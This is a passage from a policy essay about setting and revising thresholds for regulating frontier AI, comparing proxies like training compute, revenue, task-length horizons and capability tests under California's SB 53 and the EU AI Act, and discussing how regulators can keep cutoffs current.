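The earlier cases suggest six properties to look for in a proxy. The table pairs each with a case in which it was missing.

| Property | Reason | Case without it |
|---|---|---|
| It lies on the causal path to the harm | Otherwise the harm can grow while the count stays the same | Flight hours, when cracks grew with each flight |
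| Its conversion rate is stable | A fixed cutoff permits more or less harm as the rate moves | Share limits when prices rise |
| People know it early enough to act | A late count can only record the damage | Revenue tests that respond the following January |
| Outsiders can check it | The regulated company gains from a low figure | GPT-4.5's training compute, which outsiders had to estimate |
| Lowering it is costly unless the harm falls too | Otherwise people lower the number and keep the harm | Bank deposits under the British corset |
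| It is simple | People need to predict the result and apply the rule alike | The medical tables that Diver considered for pilots |

Few proxies have all six properties, because some of them conflict. In AI, a developer buys chips, trains a model, finds out what it can do and releases it, and then somebody may cause harm with it. A quantity measured later in this sequence is closer to the harm, with fewer other things left to affect the outcome, but it leaves less time to act.

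The easiest property to overlook is that the number should be hard to lower without also reducing the harm, because this matters only after the rule exists. A daily average of a bank's exposures has this property, but a figure for the last day of the quarter does not, because the bank can reduce its exposures for that day alone.

### What California's list leaves out

California's SB 53 is unusual in telling officials what to consider when they review a threshold. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. The department took public comments until June 2026 on the two cutoffs in those definitions, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

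The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, along with the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider how soon and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three considerations match three of the six properties. The list omits the causal path to the harm, the stability of the conversion rate and the cost of manipulation. Officials could still raise these points, because the law also requires them to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. But the law's stated aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development. A definition could meet that aim and still miss an older model that helps people make weapons.

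The omissions also favour the existing definitions. Training compute and revenue do fairly well on simplicity, how early they can be measured, and how easily outsiders can check them. Compute's main weaknesses are that its relation to capability changes and that there are ways to get around it, and the list includes neither.

### Prentice's criteria and a heart drug trial

Medical researchers have a stricter standard for stand-in measures. A trial that waits for patients to die can take many years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for replacing the true outcome with a surrogate. They amount to four conditions:

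1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. For patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. In symbols:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This means the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must show up in the surrogate. If a drug also affects survival by another route, the surrogate can improve while patients get worse.

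The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found a deadly example. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first gave patients a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo. After an average of ten months:

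| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.4 times the rate of the others, although the drugs had reduced the surrogate, extra heartbeats, in every patient. Extra beats did predict death, as the third condition requires. But the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, and the number of extra beats did not reflect this risk.

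A threshold resembles a medical treatment when it changes what people do. Suppose a developer avoids a legal duty by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and makes up the difference with more inference compute. Training compute, the surrogate for danger, has fallen, but the danger is the same. A correlation between training compute and capability in models built before the law can't rule this out, just as the link between extra heartbeats and death couldn't show that drugs that suppressed those beats were safe.

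Even after CAST, extra heartbeats remained a reasonable way to choose which patients to watch closely. Likewise, training compute can fail Prentice's fourth condition and still help a regulator choose which models to examine, as Heim and Koessler recommend. This works as long as the duties that the threshold triggers are light enough that developers don't change how they train to avoid them.

AI has no equivalent of the trial, because nobody can randomly assign AI developers to different rules and count the catastrophes. A regulator therefore can't establish that any proxy meets the fourth condition. It can look for signs of failure, such as developers moving work from a counted quantity to an uncounted one soon after a rule takes effect.

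### The candidates for AI

| Proxy | Link to harm | What shifts its conversion rate | When known | Who can check it | Way to lower it but keep the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Indirect, through capability | Better algorithms and data | Before training | Cloud companies | Learn from a larger model's outputs |
| Inference compute | Limits how much work a model does | Models that do more per operation | During use | Cloud companies, unless users run the model themselves | Spread the work over many accounts |
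| Test scores | Close, if the test resembles the dangerous task | Better tools and larger token budgets | After some training | Testers with access to the model | Test with too little effort |
| Task length | Shows how much a model can do alone | A new set of tasks | After some training | Testers who also have human timings | Test with too little effort |
| Revenue or research spending | Indirect, through resources | Inflation and falling costs | During or after the year | Auditors | Split the company |
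| Number of users | Strong for widespread failures, weak for one attacker | Changes in what people use the model for | After release | Mainly the developer | Sell through other companies |

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can track training compute because scaling up pre-training takes large amounts of scarce chips and energy, and that scaling laws let them roughly predict what a training run will produce. Both advantages shrink as developers get more of their gains from sources other than pre-training.

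Inference compute is closer to the moment of harm than training compute is. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models and found that commercial providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them, but that none was adequate against a government with advanced technical skills that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

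A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow as more people use a model. Under the EU AI Act, officials deciding whether to designate a model presume that it has a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. A hidden flaw in a popular model could disrupt many companies at once, even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon. User numbers are less suited to measuring weapons risk, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

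*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small step in score may be a large step in real ability. This is a serious problem for measuring the speed of progress, but less so for a threshold, which only needs to separate models above the cutoff from those below it. Whoever sets the threshold still has to find the score at which the danger begins, and the scale doesn't show where that is.

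### Task length and its margin of error

Writing a threshold in hours of task length is an attempt to solve the problem of scale. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from November 2026, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. Legislators can understand a cutoff of "a week of expert work" more easily than one of 10²⁶ operations.

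The hours are less reliable than they look. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. About four engineers had typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

Nguyen and Fithian then estimated how the time a task takes a person relates to its difficulty for an AI model. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller advance than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both increases are tenfold. A threshold set at 10 minutes would have separated models of almost equal ability.

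At the other end of the scale, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported in January that METR's task suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator could not have said with confidence whether the model was above or below a legal cutoff of 10 hours, or even 50.

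METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human timings might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

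The trend is therefore much more reliable than the level, and a threshold depends on the level. Fast progress makes the error less costly, though. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate:

1.2 × 3.6 ≈ 4.3 months

A cutoff that is wrong by this factor triggers about four months too early or too late. That error is tolerable when the cutoff determines who must notify a regulator, but not when it determines whether to release a model that might be dangerous.

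Longer tasks also tend to be harder to mark. METR's November update included open-ended work, such as designing new tests of AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the tests the models designed were useful. So a horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers could overstate what a model can do in work that depends on judgement. But the same horizon may be a fair guide to the danger from hacking, where success is easy to check.

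### Capability thresholds

A major strength of capability thresholds is that they work however a developer produced the capability. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation all weaken the link between training compute and danger, but a good test should still detect whether a model can plan an attack on a power grid.

A regulator can also derive the cutoff from the harm, at least in principle. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends deciding how much risk is acceptable, tracing the routes from a capability to the harm, and finding the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. Suppose society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses a model to make a dangerous pathogen, and that 20 people a year would try. The highest acceptable chance of success per attempt is about:

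0.001 / 20 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The formula c = H/k applies here too, with the number of attempts as the conversion rate k. If 200 people try, the cutoff has to fall to 1 in 200,000, even though the model has not changed. Developers have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, and less often how likely that harm is, so their cutoffs may allow quite different levels of risk in biology and hacking.

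The main objection to capability thresholds is that the developer usually controls the test. It has the model, pays for the testing and benefits from a low score. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would reward developers for not looking for them. Some capabilities also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

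Outside testers can answer part of this objection, but only if they have access to the model and a large enough budget. Another answer is to use a different quantity, such as training compute, to decide who must test, so that a developer can't avoid the duty by choosing not to test.

### From effective compute to risk reports

AI companies once used this arrangement in their safety policies. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to decide when to test for those capabilities. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, used fourfold steps, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used sixfold steps. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for tests about every three months to catch improvements made after pre-training.

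The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates imply that effective compute grows 10-fold to 30-fold a year. At those rates, the steps correspond to these intervals:

| Step in effective compute | At 10-fold growth a year | At 30-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 4× (Anthropic) | 7.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 6× (Google DeepMind) | 9.3 months | 6.3 months |

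Anthropic also built in a safety margin. It intended its warning tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Since it tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that fell just short of triggering the warning would be tested again before it became dangerous. This only works if the company can measure effective compute, but estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

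A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a preliminary assessment of every new model. A model then needed a comprehensive assessment if tests in risky areas showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of improvements after pre-training had accumulated. The company was by then inferring effective compute largely from test results, so the measure had come to reflect capability more than the number of operations.

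Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reorganised the policy in February around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports that the company publishes, with provisions for external review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the old policy had a binary trigger, which required the company to stop training past a certain point unless it could be sure of safety, while the new one allows more flexible responses. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current text, Version 3.4 (2026), keeps the new structure.

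Anthropic still uses capability thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated ones for new biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the research threshold concerns whether AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met this threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

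These statements are compatible because the threshold no longer depends on one model. If the worry is that AI development will speed up beyond anyone's control, the pace of research tracks the harm more closely than a count of operations does. Using a forecast also gives the company time to prepare. But outsiders can hardly check the figure, since it requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

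Company-set thresholds are also easy for the company to change. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has a reason to stress these failures. Some revisions may have been improvements, but a company that sets the threshold it is tested against can choose one that suits it.

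### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of models, which avoids the problem of measuring models. Their illustrative threshold covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Counting planned spending avoids the delay in the state laws' revenue tests. A spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with few customers.

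Their best argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. It might also have two models that are not very dangerous alone but could be together, such as a skilled agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weak one that does.

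A company is also easier to define than a model. Developers constantly retrain and combine their models, so a law that applies to each "new model" has to specify how much change makes a model new, as the European Commission did with its one-third rule. Under the Carnegie proposal, a company could report regularly on everything it is training, storing or offering to customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation, where products change quickly and many duties depend on the size of the institution. Drug regulators approve individual products, but a drug does not usually change after it leaves the factory.

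A developer could try to divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so attempts to split would be obvious. Deciding which spending counts may be harder. A company that makes both phones and AI models could record the cost of many of its engineers as phone spending.

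The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies below the cutoff. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to develop today and better algorithms reduce the cost threefold a year, the lowest of the main estimates. Three years later it would cost:

$1 billion / 3³ ≈ $37 million

Hundreds of companies could afford that. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this problem. They suggest strengthening society's defences, and argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight because new dangers are likely to appear there first. That is a good argument for using a spending threshold to watch the frontier, but not for using one to control a danger that has already spread.

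### Combining two tests

Since every proxy misses something, lawmakers often combine two. Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 harmless. Test A catches 8 of the dangerous ones and 12 of the harmless ones, and test B catches 7 and 18. If their errors are independent, the number of models that both tests catch is:

Dangerous: 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6

Harmless: 90 × (12/90) × (18/90) = 2.4

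To find how many at least one test catches, add the two results and subtract the overlap:

Dangerous: 8 + 7 − 5.6 = 9.4

Harmless: 12 + 18 − 2.4 = 27.6

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Test B alone | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Both A and B | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Either A or B | 9.4 | 0.6 | 27.6 |

The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Using test A alone instead of requiring both tests prevents 2.4 misses but adds 9.6 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 4 times as bad. Switching from A alone to either test prevents another 1.4 misses but adds 15.6 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad. If a false alarm means filling in a form and a miss could mean a pandemic, the either-or rule is clearly better. The choice is harder if a false alarm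 delays a useful medical model by a year.

Two tests' errors are rarely independent. Suppose test A catches 8 of 10 dangerous models and test B catches 7. If A catches every dangerous model that B catches, a rule that requires both tests to flag a model catches 7, and a rule that requires either one catches only 8. If the tests overlap as little as possible, the first rule catches 5 and the second catches all 10. A second test therefore adds most to an either-or rule when it catches what the first one misses. Tests that use similar quantities, such as training compute and its cost, add little to each other.

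The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The revenue threshold exempts small companies, but it doesn't extend the duties to any model below the compute threshold, however much the developer earns. Developers can also avoid the duties by staying under either threshold, just as Nvidia could avoid the 2022 chip limits by reducing only link speed.

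Lawmakers can't fix this by changing "and" to "or", because the rule would then cover supermarkets and airlines with revenue above $500 million. An either-or rule needs a second test that makes sense by itself, such as spending on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both "and" and "or" rules. Europe's rule is close to either-or, since a model can qualify through its compute or through a decision by the Commission.

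Under the state laws, the compute test alone triggers the lighter duties, so a start-up with little revenue is not entirely exempt.

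## Keeping a threshold up to date

Even a well-chosen proxy tracks the harm less closely over time, so somebody has to revise the cutoff periodically. For training compute, that can mean either raising or lowering it.

Suppose a law sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, and developers use four times as much compute in their largest training runs. Both rates are illustrative, and near the low end of current estimates. If lawmakers want to keep covering every model as capable as one at the original cutoff, they have to lower the number. After three years it should be:

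10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP

If they want to cover only the models closest to the frontier, they have to raise it:

10²⁵ × 4³ ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The two answers differ by a factor of about 1,700, and which one to use depends on the harm. A rule against models that can help a novice build a weapon has to use the lower one, because an old model stays dangerous after better ones appear. A rule meant to warn officials about new capabilities can use the higher one, because these usually appear first in the largest models. Leaving the cutoff at 10²⁵ works poorly for both rules.

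Raising the cutoff increases the harm an exempt model could do. Even with a fixed cutoff, better algorithms give a model just below it 27 times as much effective compute after three years. If the cutoff also rises 64-fold, both k and c in the formula harm = k × c go up, and the most capable exempt model can have 27 × 64 = 1,728 times as much effective compute.

### The proposal to raise Europe's cutoff to 10²⁶

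Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's research service, identify two more reasons to change the threshold. As society adapts, a capability that was once dangerous may become less so, for instance because defenders use AI too. Regulators also have limited staff to examine models. Both are mainly reasons to raise the threshold, whereas better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

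Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Each review would cover how many models exceed the threshold, how much recent models have improved, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many older models. Lawmakers could exclude those by date, but that would complicate the rule.

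The capacity argument has some merit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If a thorough evaluation took four people three months, the whole unit could complete 36 a year if it did nothing else. But staffing doesn't limit how many developers can send notifications, so officials could keep a low cutoff for notification and use a higher one to choose which models to evaluate. The European Commission says in an online Q&A that it could add thresholds as well as change the existing one.

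The study also assumed that developers would not keep reusing the same base models and improving them with post-training that takes little compute. It says compute thresholds would stop working if they did, but it found no sign of this happening. The experts finished their work in June 2025. Two months later, the release of GPT-5, which shifted toward post-training, cast doubt on the assumption. Training compute has since grown again, but one of the twice-yearly reviews the study proposed would have had to address the shift.

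### How many models a fixed cutoff will catch

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It first uses spending on chips, computing power per dollar, and the length of the run to estimate the compute used in each year's largest training run. It then estimates how many models developers will release and spreads compute among them in roughly the same pattern as in the past, with a few models near the top and many far below. Finally, it samples randomly from that distribution and counts the models above the threshold.

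Epoch AI ran three scenarios with different assumptions about spending, the total number of models and the number near the frontier.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | New notable models in 2030 | Above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | About 80 | 528 |

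The number of covered models grows at an increasing rate because the largest training runs move further above the cutoff. When the largest run uses 10 times the cutoff, a model needs a tenth of that run's compute to be covered. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a year later a model needs only about 2% of the largest run's compute, which many more developers can afford.

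These projections are likely to be lower than the number of models a law would cover, because Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used, and counts all versions trained from one base model as one. The gap is largest for models far below the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but classed only 156 as notable.

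The projections also suggest that the recommended 10²⁶ threshold would soon have become outdated. Erben and colleagues wanted to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, so the threshold would have covered very few models when the study came out. In the median projection, the number of models above the threshold passes 10 around the start of 2026 and reaches 30 a year later. The threshold would therefore have covered the intended number for less than a year before it needed raising again.

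Kumar and Manning's forecast for GovAI, an AI policy research centre, gives a 90% chance that between 45 and 148 models will be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would be above the existing 10²⁵ cutoff at three dates from August 2025 to August 2026. Their uncertainty ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models, too wide for a regulator to have used in planning its staffing.

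### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold avoids this growth by rising with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

Suppose the largest run used 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what GPT-6's reported cluster could perform in 90 days. The cutoff would then be a tenth of that, 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's efficient models would all fall well below it. A relative threshold therefore removes the false alarms from old models, but it still misses dangerous models that better algorithms let developers train with less compute. It can even miss more of them, because a model can drop below the cutoff when a competitor trains a bigger one, while remaining just as dangerous.

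Erben and colleagues also argue that developers would find it hard to plan, since their duties would depend on what a competitor does, and that they might choose what to disclose in order to move the cutoff. A company could exaggerate its largest training run to raise the cutoff, which could exempt its own smaller models, or conceal a large run to keep the cutoff low and leave its rivals with more paperwork. Outsiders had to guess the training compute of GPT-4.5, so a regulator that relied on public figures would be easy to mislead. Basing the cutoff on the trend across many frontier models would make it less dependent on any one company's figure.

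### Automatic indexing

Indexing works well when a reliable statistic measures the drift. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, adopted a rule that indexes several of its thresholds to consumer prices. It first raised some of them to make up for past inflation. For example, its annual audit and reporting rules now generally start at $1 billion in assets instead of $500 million. The FDIC will then adjust the thresholds every two years, or sooner if prices have risen by more than 8% since the last adjustment:

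new cutoff = old cutoff × (price index now / price index at the last adjustment)

A $1 billion cutoff indexed to inflation rises to about $1.06 billion after two years of 3% inflation. Once the agency has chosen the starting figure and the index, banks have little left to lobby about. Congress never indexed the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, so inflation made it stricter for half a century.

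The same method would suit the $500 million revenue test in the American state AI laws. It would be much harder to apply to their compute test. Nobody publishes an official index of algorithmic efficiency, and the estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After three years, a 10²⁵ cutoff indexed to those two rates would be:

10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³

10²⁵ / 60³ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹

The higher estimate gives a cutoff 8,000 times lower. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for *ablation studies*, in which researchers train a model with and without a particular improvement to measure how much compute it saves. Such studies would narrow the range, but Erben and colleagues say that running them at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive.

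An index that follows the largest training runs would be much less uncertain. Erben and colleagues estimate that these runs grow 4-fold to 5-fold a year, which would put the cutoff between 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁷ after three years, a range of only a factor of two. The formula that raises the cutoff is therefore far easier to calculate than the one that lowers it. Officials may be tempted to choose it for that reason, even when lowering the cutoff would better match the harm.

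### Scheduled reviews

Experts reviewing a threshold can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as test results or a new training method. Between reviews, however, the threshold can drift away from the harm it is meant to track, and how far it drifts depends heavily on what it measures.

| Time between reviews | Largest training runs (4× a year) | Algorithmic efficiency (3× a year) | Consumer prices (3% a year) |
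|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2× | 1.7× | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 4× | 3× | 3% |
| 2 years | 16× | 9× | 6% |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 243× | 16% |

A review every five years is reasonable for a cutoff measured in dollars but useless for one measured in FLOP. Even with two reviews a year, Erben and colleagues would set each cutoff high enough to allow for the twofold growth expected before the next review.

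Developers can also schedule training runs around known review dates, much as banks shrink their balance sheets before a reporting date. The study therefore leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff. That body could still hold two reviews a year if its staff collected evidence throughout the year and normally changed the threshold only on fixed dates. An emergency procedure could deal with a sudden breakthrough.

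Someone also needs the authority to act on a review. The European Union gave that authority to the Commission, while California's Legislature kept it.

### Europe's power to amend the threshold

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ cutoff through a *delegated act*, a measure that amends certain parts of a law without the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. According to the Commission's Q&A, an update would aim to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". Because the largest runs are growing so fast, an update would probably raise the threshold.

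In a document dated 20 January 2025, France urged the European Commission to update the threshold before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August that year, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. The request was part of a French submission on simplifying EU rules and helping European AI companies.

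Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher cutoff to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of serious risks from AI, also supported a revision, and wanted developers to be able to rebut the presumption that their model poses a systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader effort to simplify digital rules.

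Developers can already rebut a classification with evidence about their model. The easier this is, the less harm an outdated low cutoff does, because developers can have harmless models removed one at a time. Rebuttals don't help with harmful models that fall below the cutoff, since their developers have no reason to ask for more duties. Each rebuttal also takes time from the same small staff.

The revision then slowed down. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press coverage. But in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. The April version of the Commission's FAQ lists the threshold among the parts of the Act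 that the Commission can amend by itself.

Lawmakers did amend other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, giving companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the changes did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

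The European case shows that a regulator with the power to change a threshold quickly may not do so. France asked for an update in January 2025, and 15 months later the Commission had not promised one. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would have grown more than fivefold in that time.

### California's yearly recommendations

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill. The department can recommend new definitions, but they take effect only if the Legislature adopts them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

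The first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the register of agency reports in the State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed. If legislators pass a bill based on the report in 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Some of the evidence behind it would then be about 18 months old, because the department took public comments until June 2026. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, it would increase eightfold over those 18 months.

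A good argument for accepting this delay is that changing the cutoff changes which companies have legal duties, and elected legislators answer to voters for such decisions more directly than a department does. A yearly public report also makes it harder for legislators to ignore drift. But if they still do nothing, the old number stays in force, whereas an indexing rule would let it change without further legislation.

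Lawmakers could choose the threshold's purpose and leave the calculation to officials. A law might tell a government department to keep the threshold at a tenth the size of the largest known training run, or at the level where tests show a particular dangerous capability. The department would need technical skill but would have less political discretion.

### Protection when the number is out of date

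Every method of revision is sometimes late, so a rule also needs ways to limit the damage from an outdated threshold. Europe's main protection is the Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the cutoff. Officials can consider test results, the number of users, how easily the model can be scaled up and what tools it can use. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model.

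According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a designated developer can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. The same article requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. If the list shows why each model is on it, outsiders will be able to see how often officials use their power to designate models. If officials never use that power, it can protect people only by making developers behave more carefully in case they do.

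Officials designate models one at a time, and they must first suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. The February note also listed the systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had given lower priority. If that means less work on the criteria for designation, the EU will depend more on the compute cutoff while it decides what to do about that cutoff.

Sampling can find models that nobody suspects. A regulator could pick some at random from just below the cutoff, say between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and test them for dangerous capabilities. The share that fails gives an estimate of how many dangerous models the threshold misses. Small samples offer limited comfort, however. If one model in ten were dangerous, the chance that 20 random models would all be harmless is:

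0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Finding no dangerous models in a sample of 20 would therefore leave considerable doubt. Testing models that are unusually capable for their compute would find more dangerous ones for the same effort. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for such models to catch developers who underreport compute, but the method would also find honest developers with very efficient training. The regulator would still need a random sample to estimate how many dangerous models the threshold misses, because a sample chosen for high capability would exaggerate the number. Anyone can test models with downloadable weights, but testing others properly may require the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

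A regulator can also detect misses by recording incidents involving models below the threshold. California's law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents with their frontier models, but only encourages them to report incidents with smaller ones. Members of the public can also file reports, but the yearly summary of incidents will probably still undercount the cases that would show the threshold is too high. Requiring the same short report for serious incidents with any general-purpose model would correct this, but it would extend one duty to small developers. Even complete records would come too late to prevent the worst harms, so the regulator would also need to count near misses and failed safety tests.

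An expiry date sets a deadline for a decision, but its effect depends on what happens if nobody makes one. If the whole rule lapses, companies that want no rule only have to delay its renewal. It is safer to put the expiry date on a temporary loosening, so that the stricter number returns by default. With a three-month expiry date, the trading control that Citigroup loosened in March 2020 would have gone back to 5% unless somebody argued for keeping it higher. Similarly, an AI law could require that if officials miss a review date, the cutoff moves by a published formula until they decide.

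### Predictability, accuracy and pressure to weaken the rule

A cutoff that followed every new piece of evidence would be more accurate but harder for developers to plan around. According to Erben and colleagues, a large training run typically takes 2 to 6 months, and developers plan the chips and buildings for it 3 to 12 months before it begins. Suddenly lowering the cutoff could bring a half-trained model under duties its developer had not budgeted for. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range for future cutoffs, based on the growth of the largest runs. Regulators could also set a minimum time between changes, except in emergencies.

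An unexpected change to a threshold matters much less when the duties it triggers are light. A developer that suddenly has to file a notification loses a few days' work, while one that has to commission an independent audit may have to delay a release. Regulators can therefore change a notification threshold often and give more warning before they change one that triggers heavier duties.

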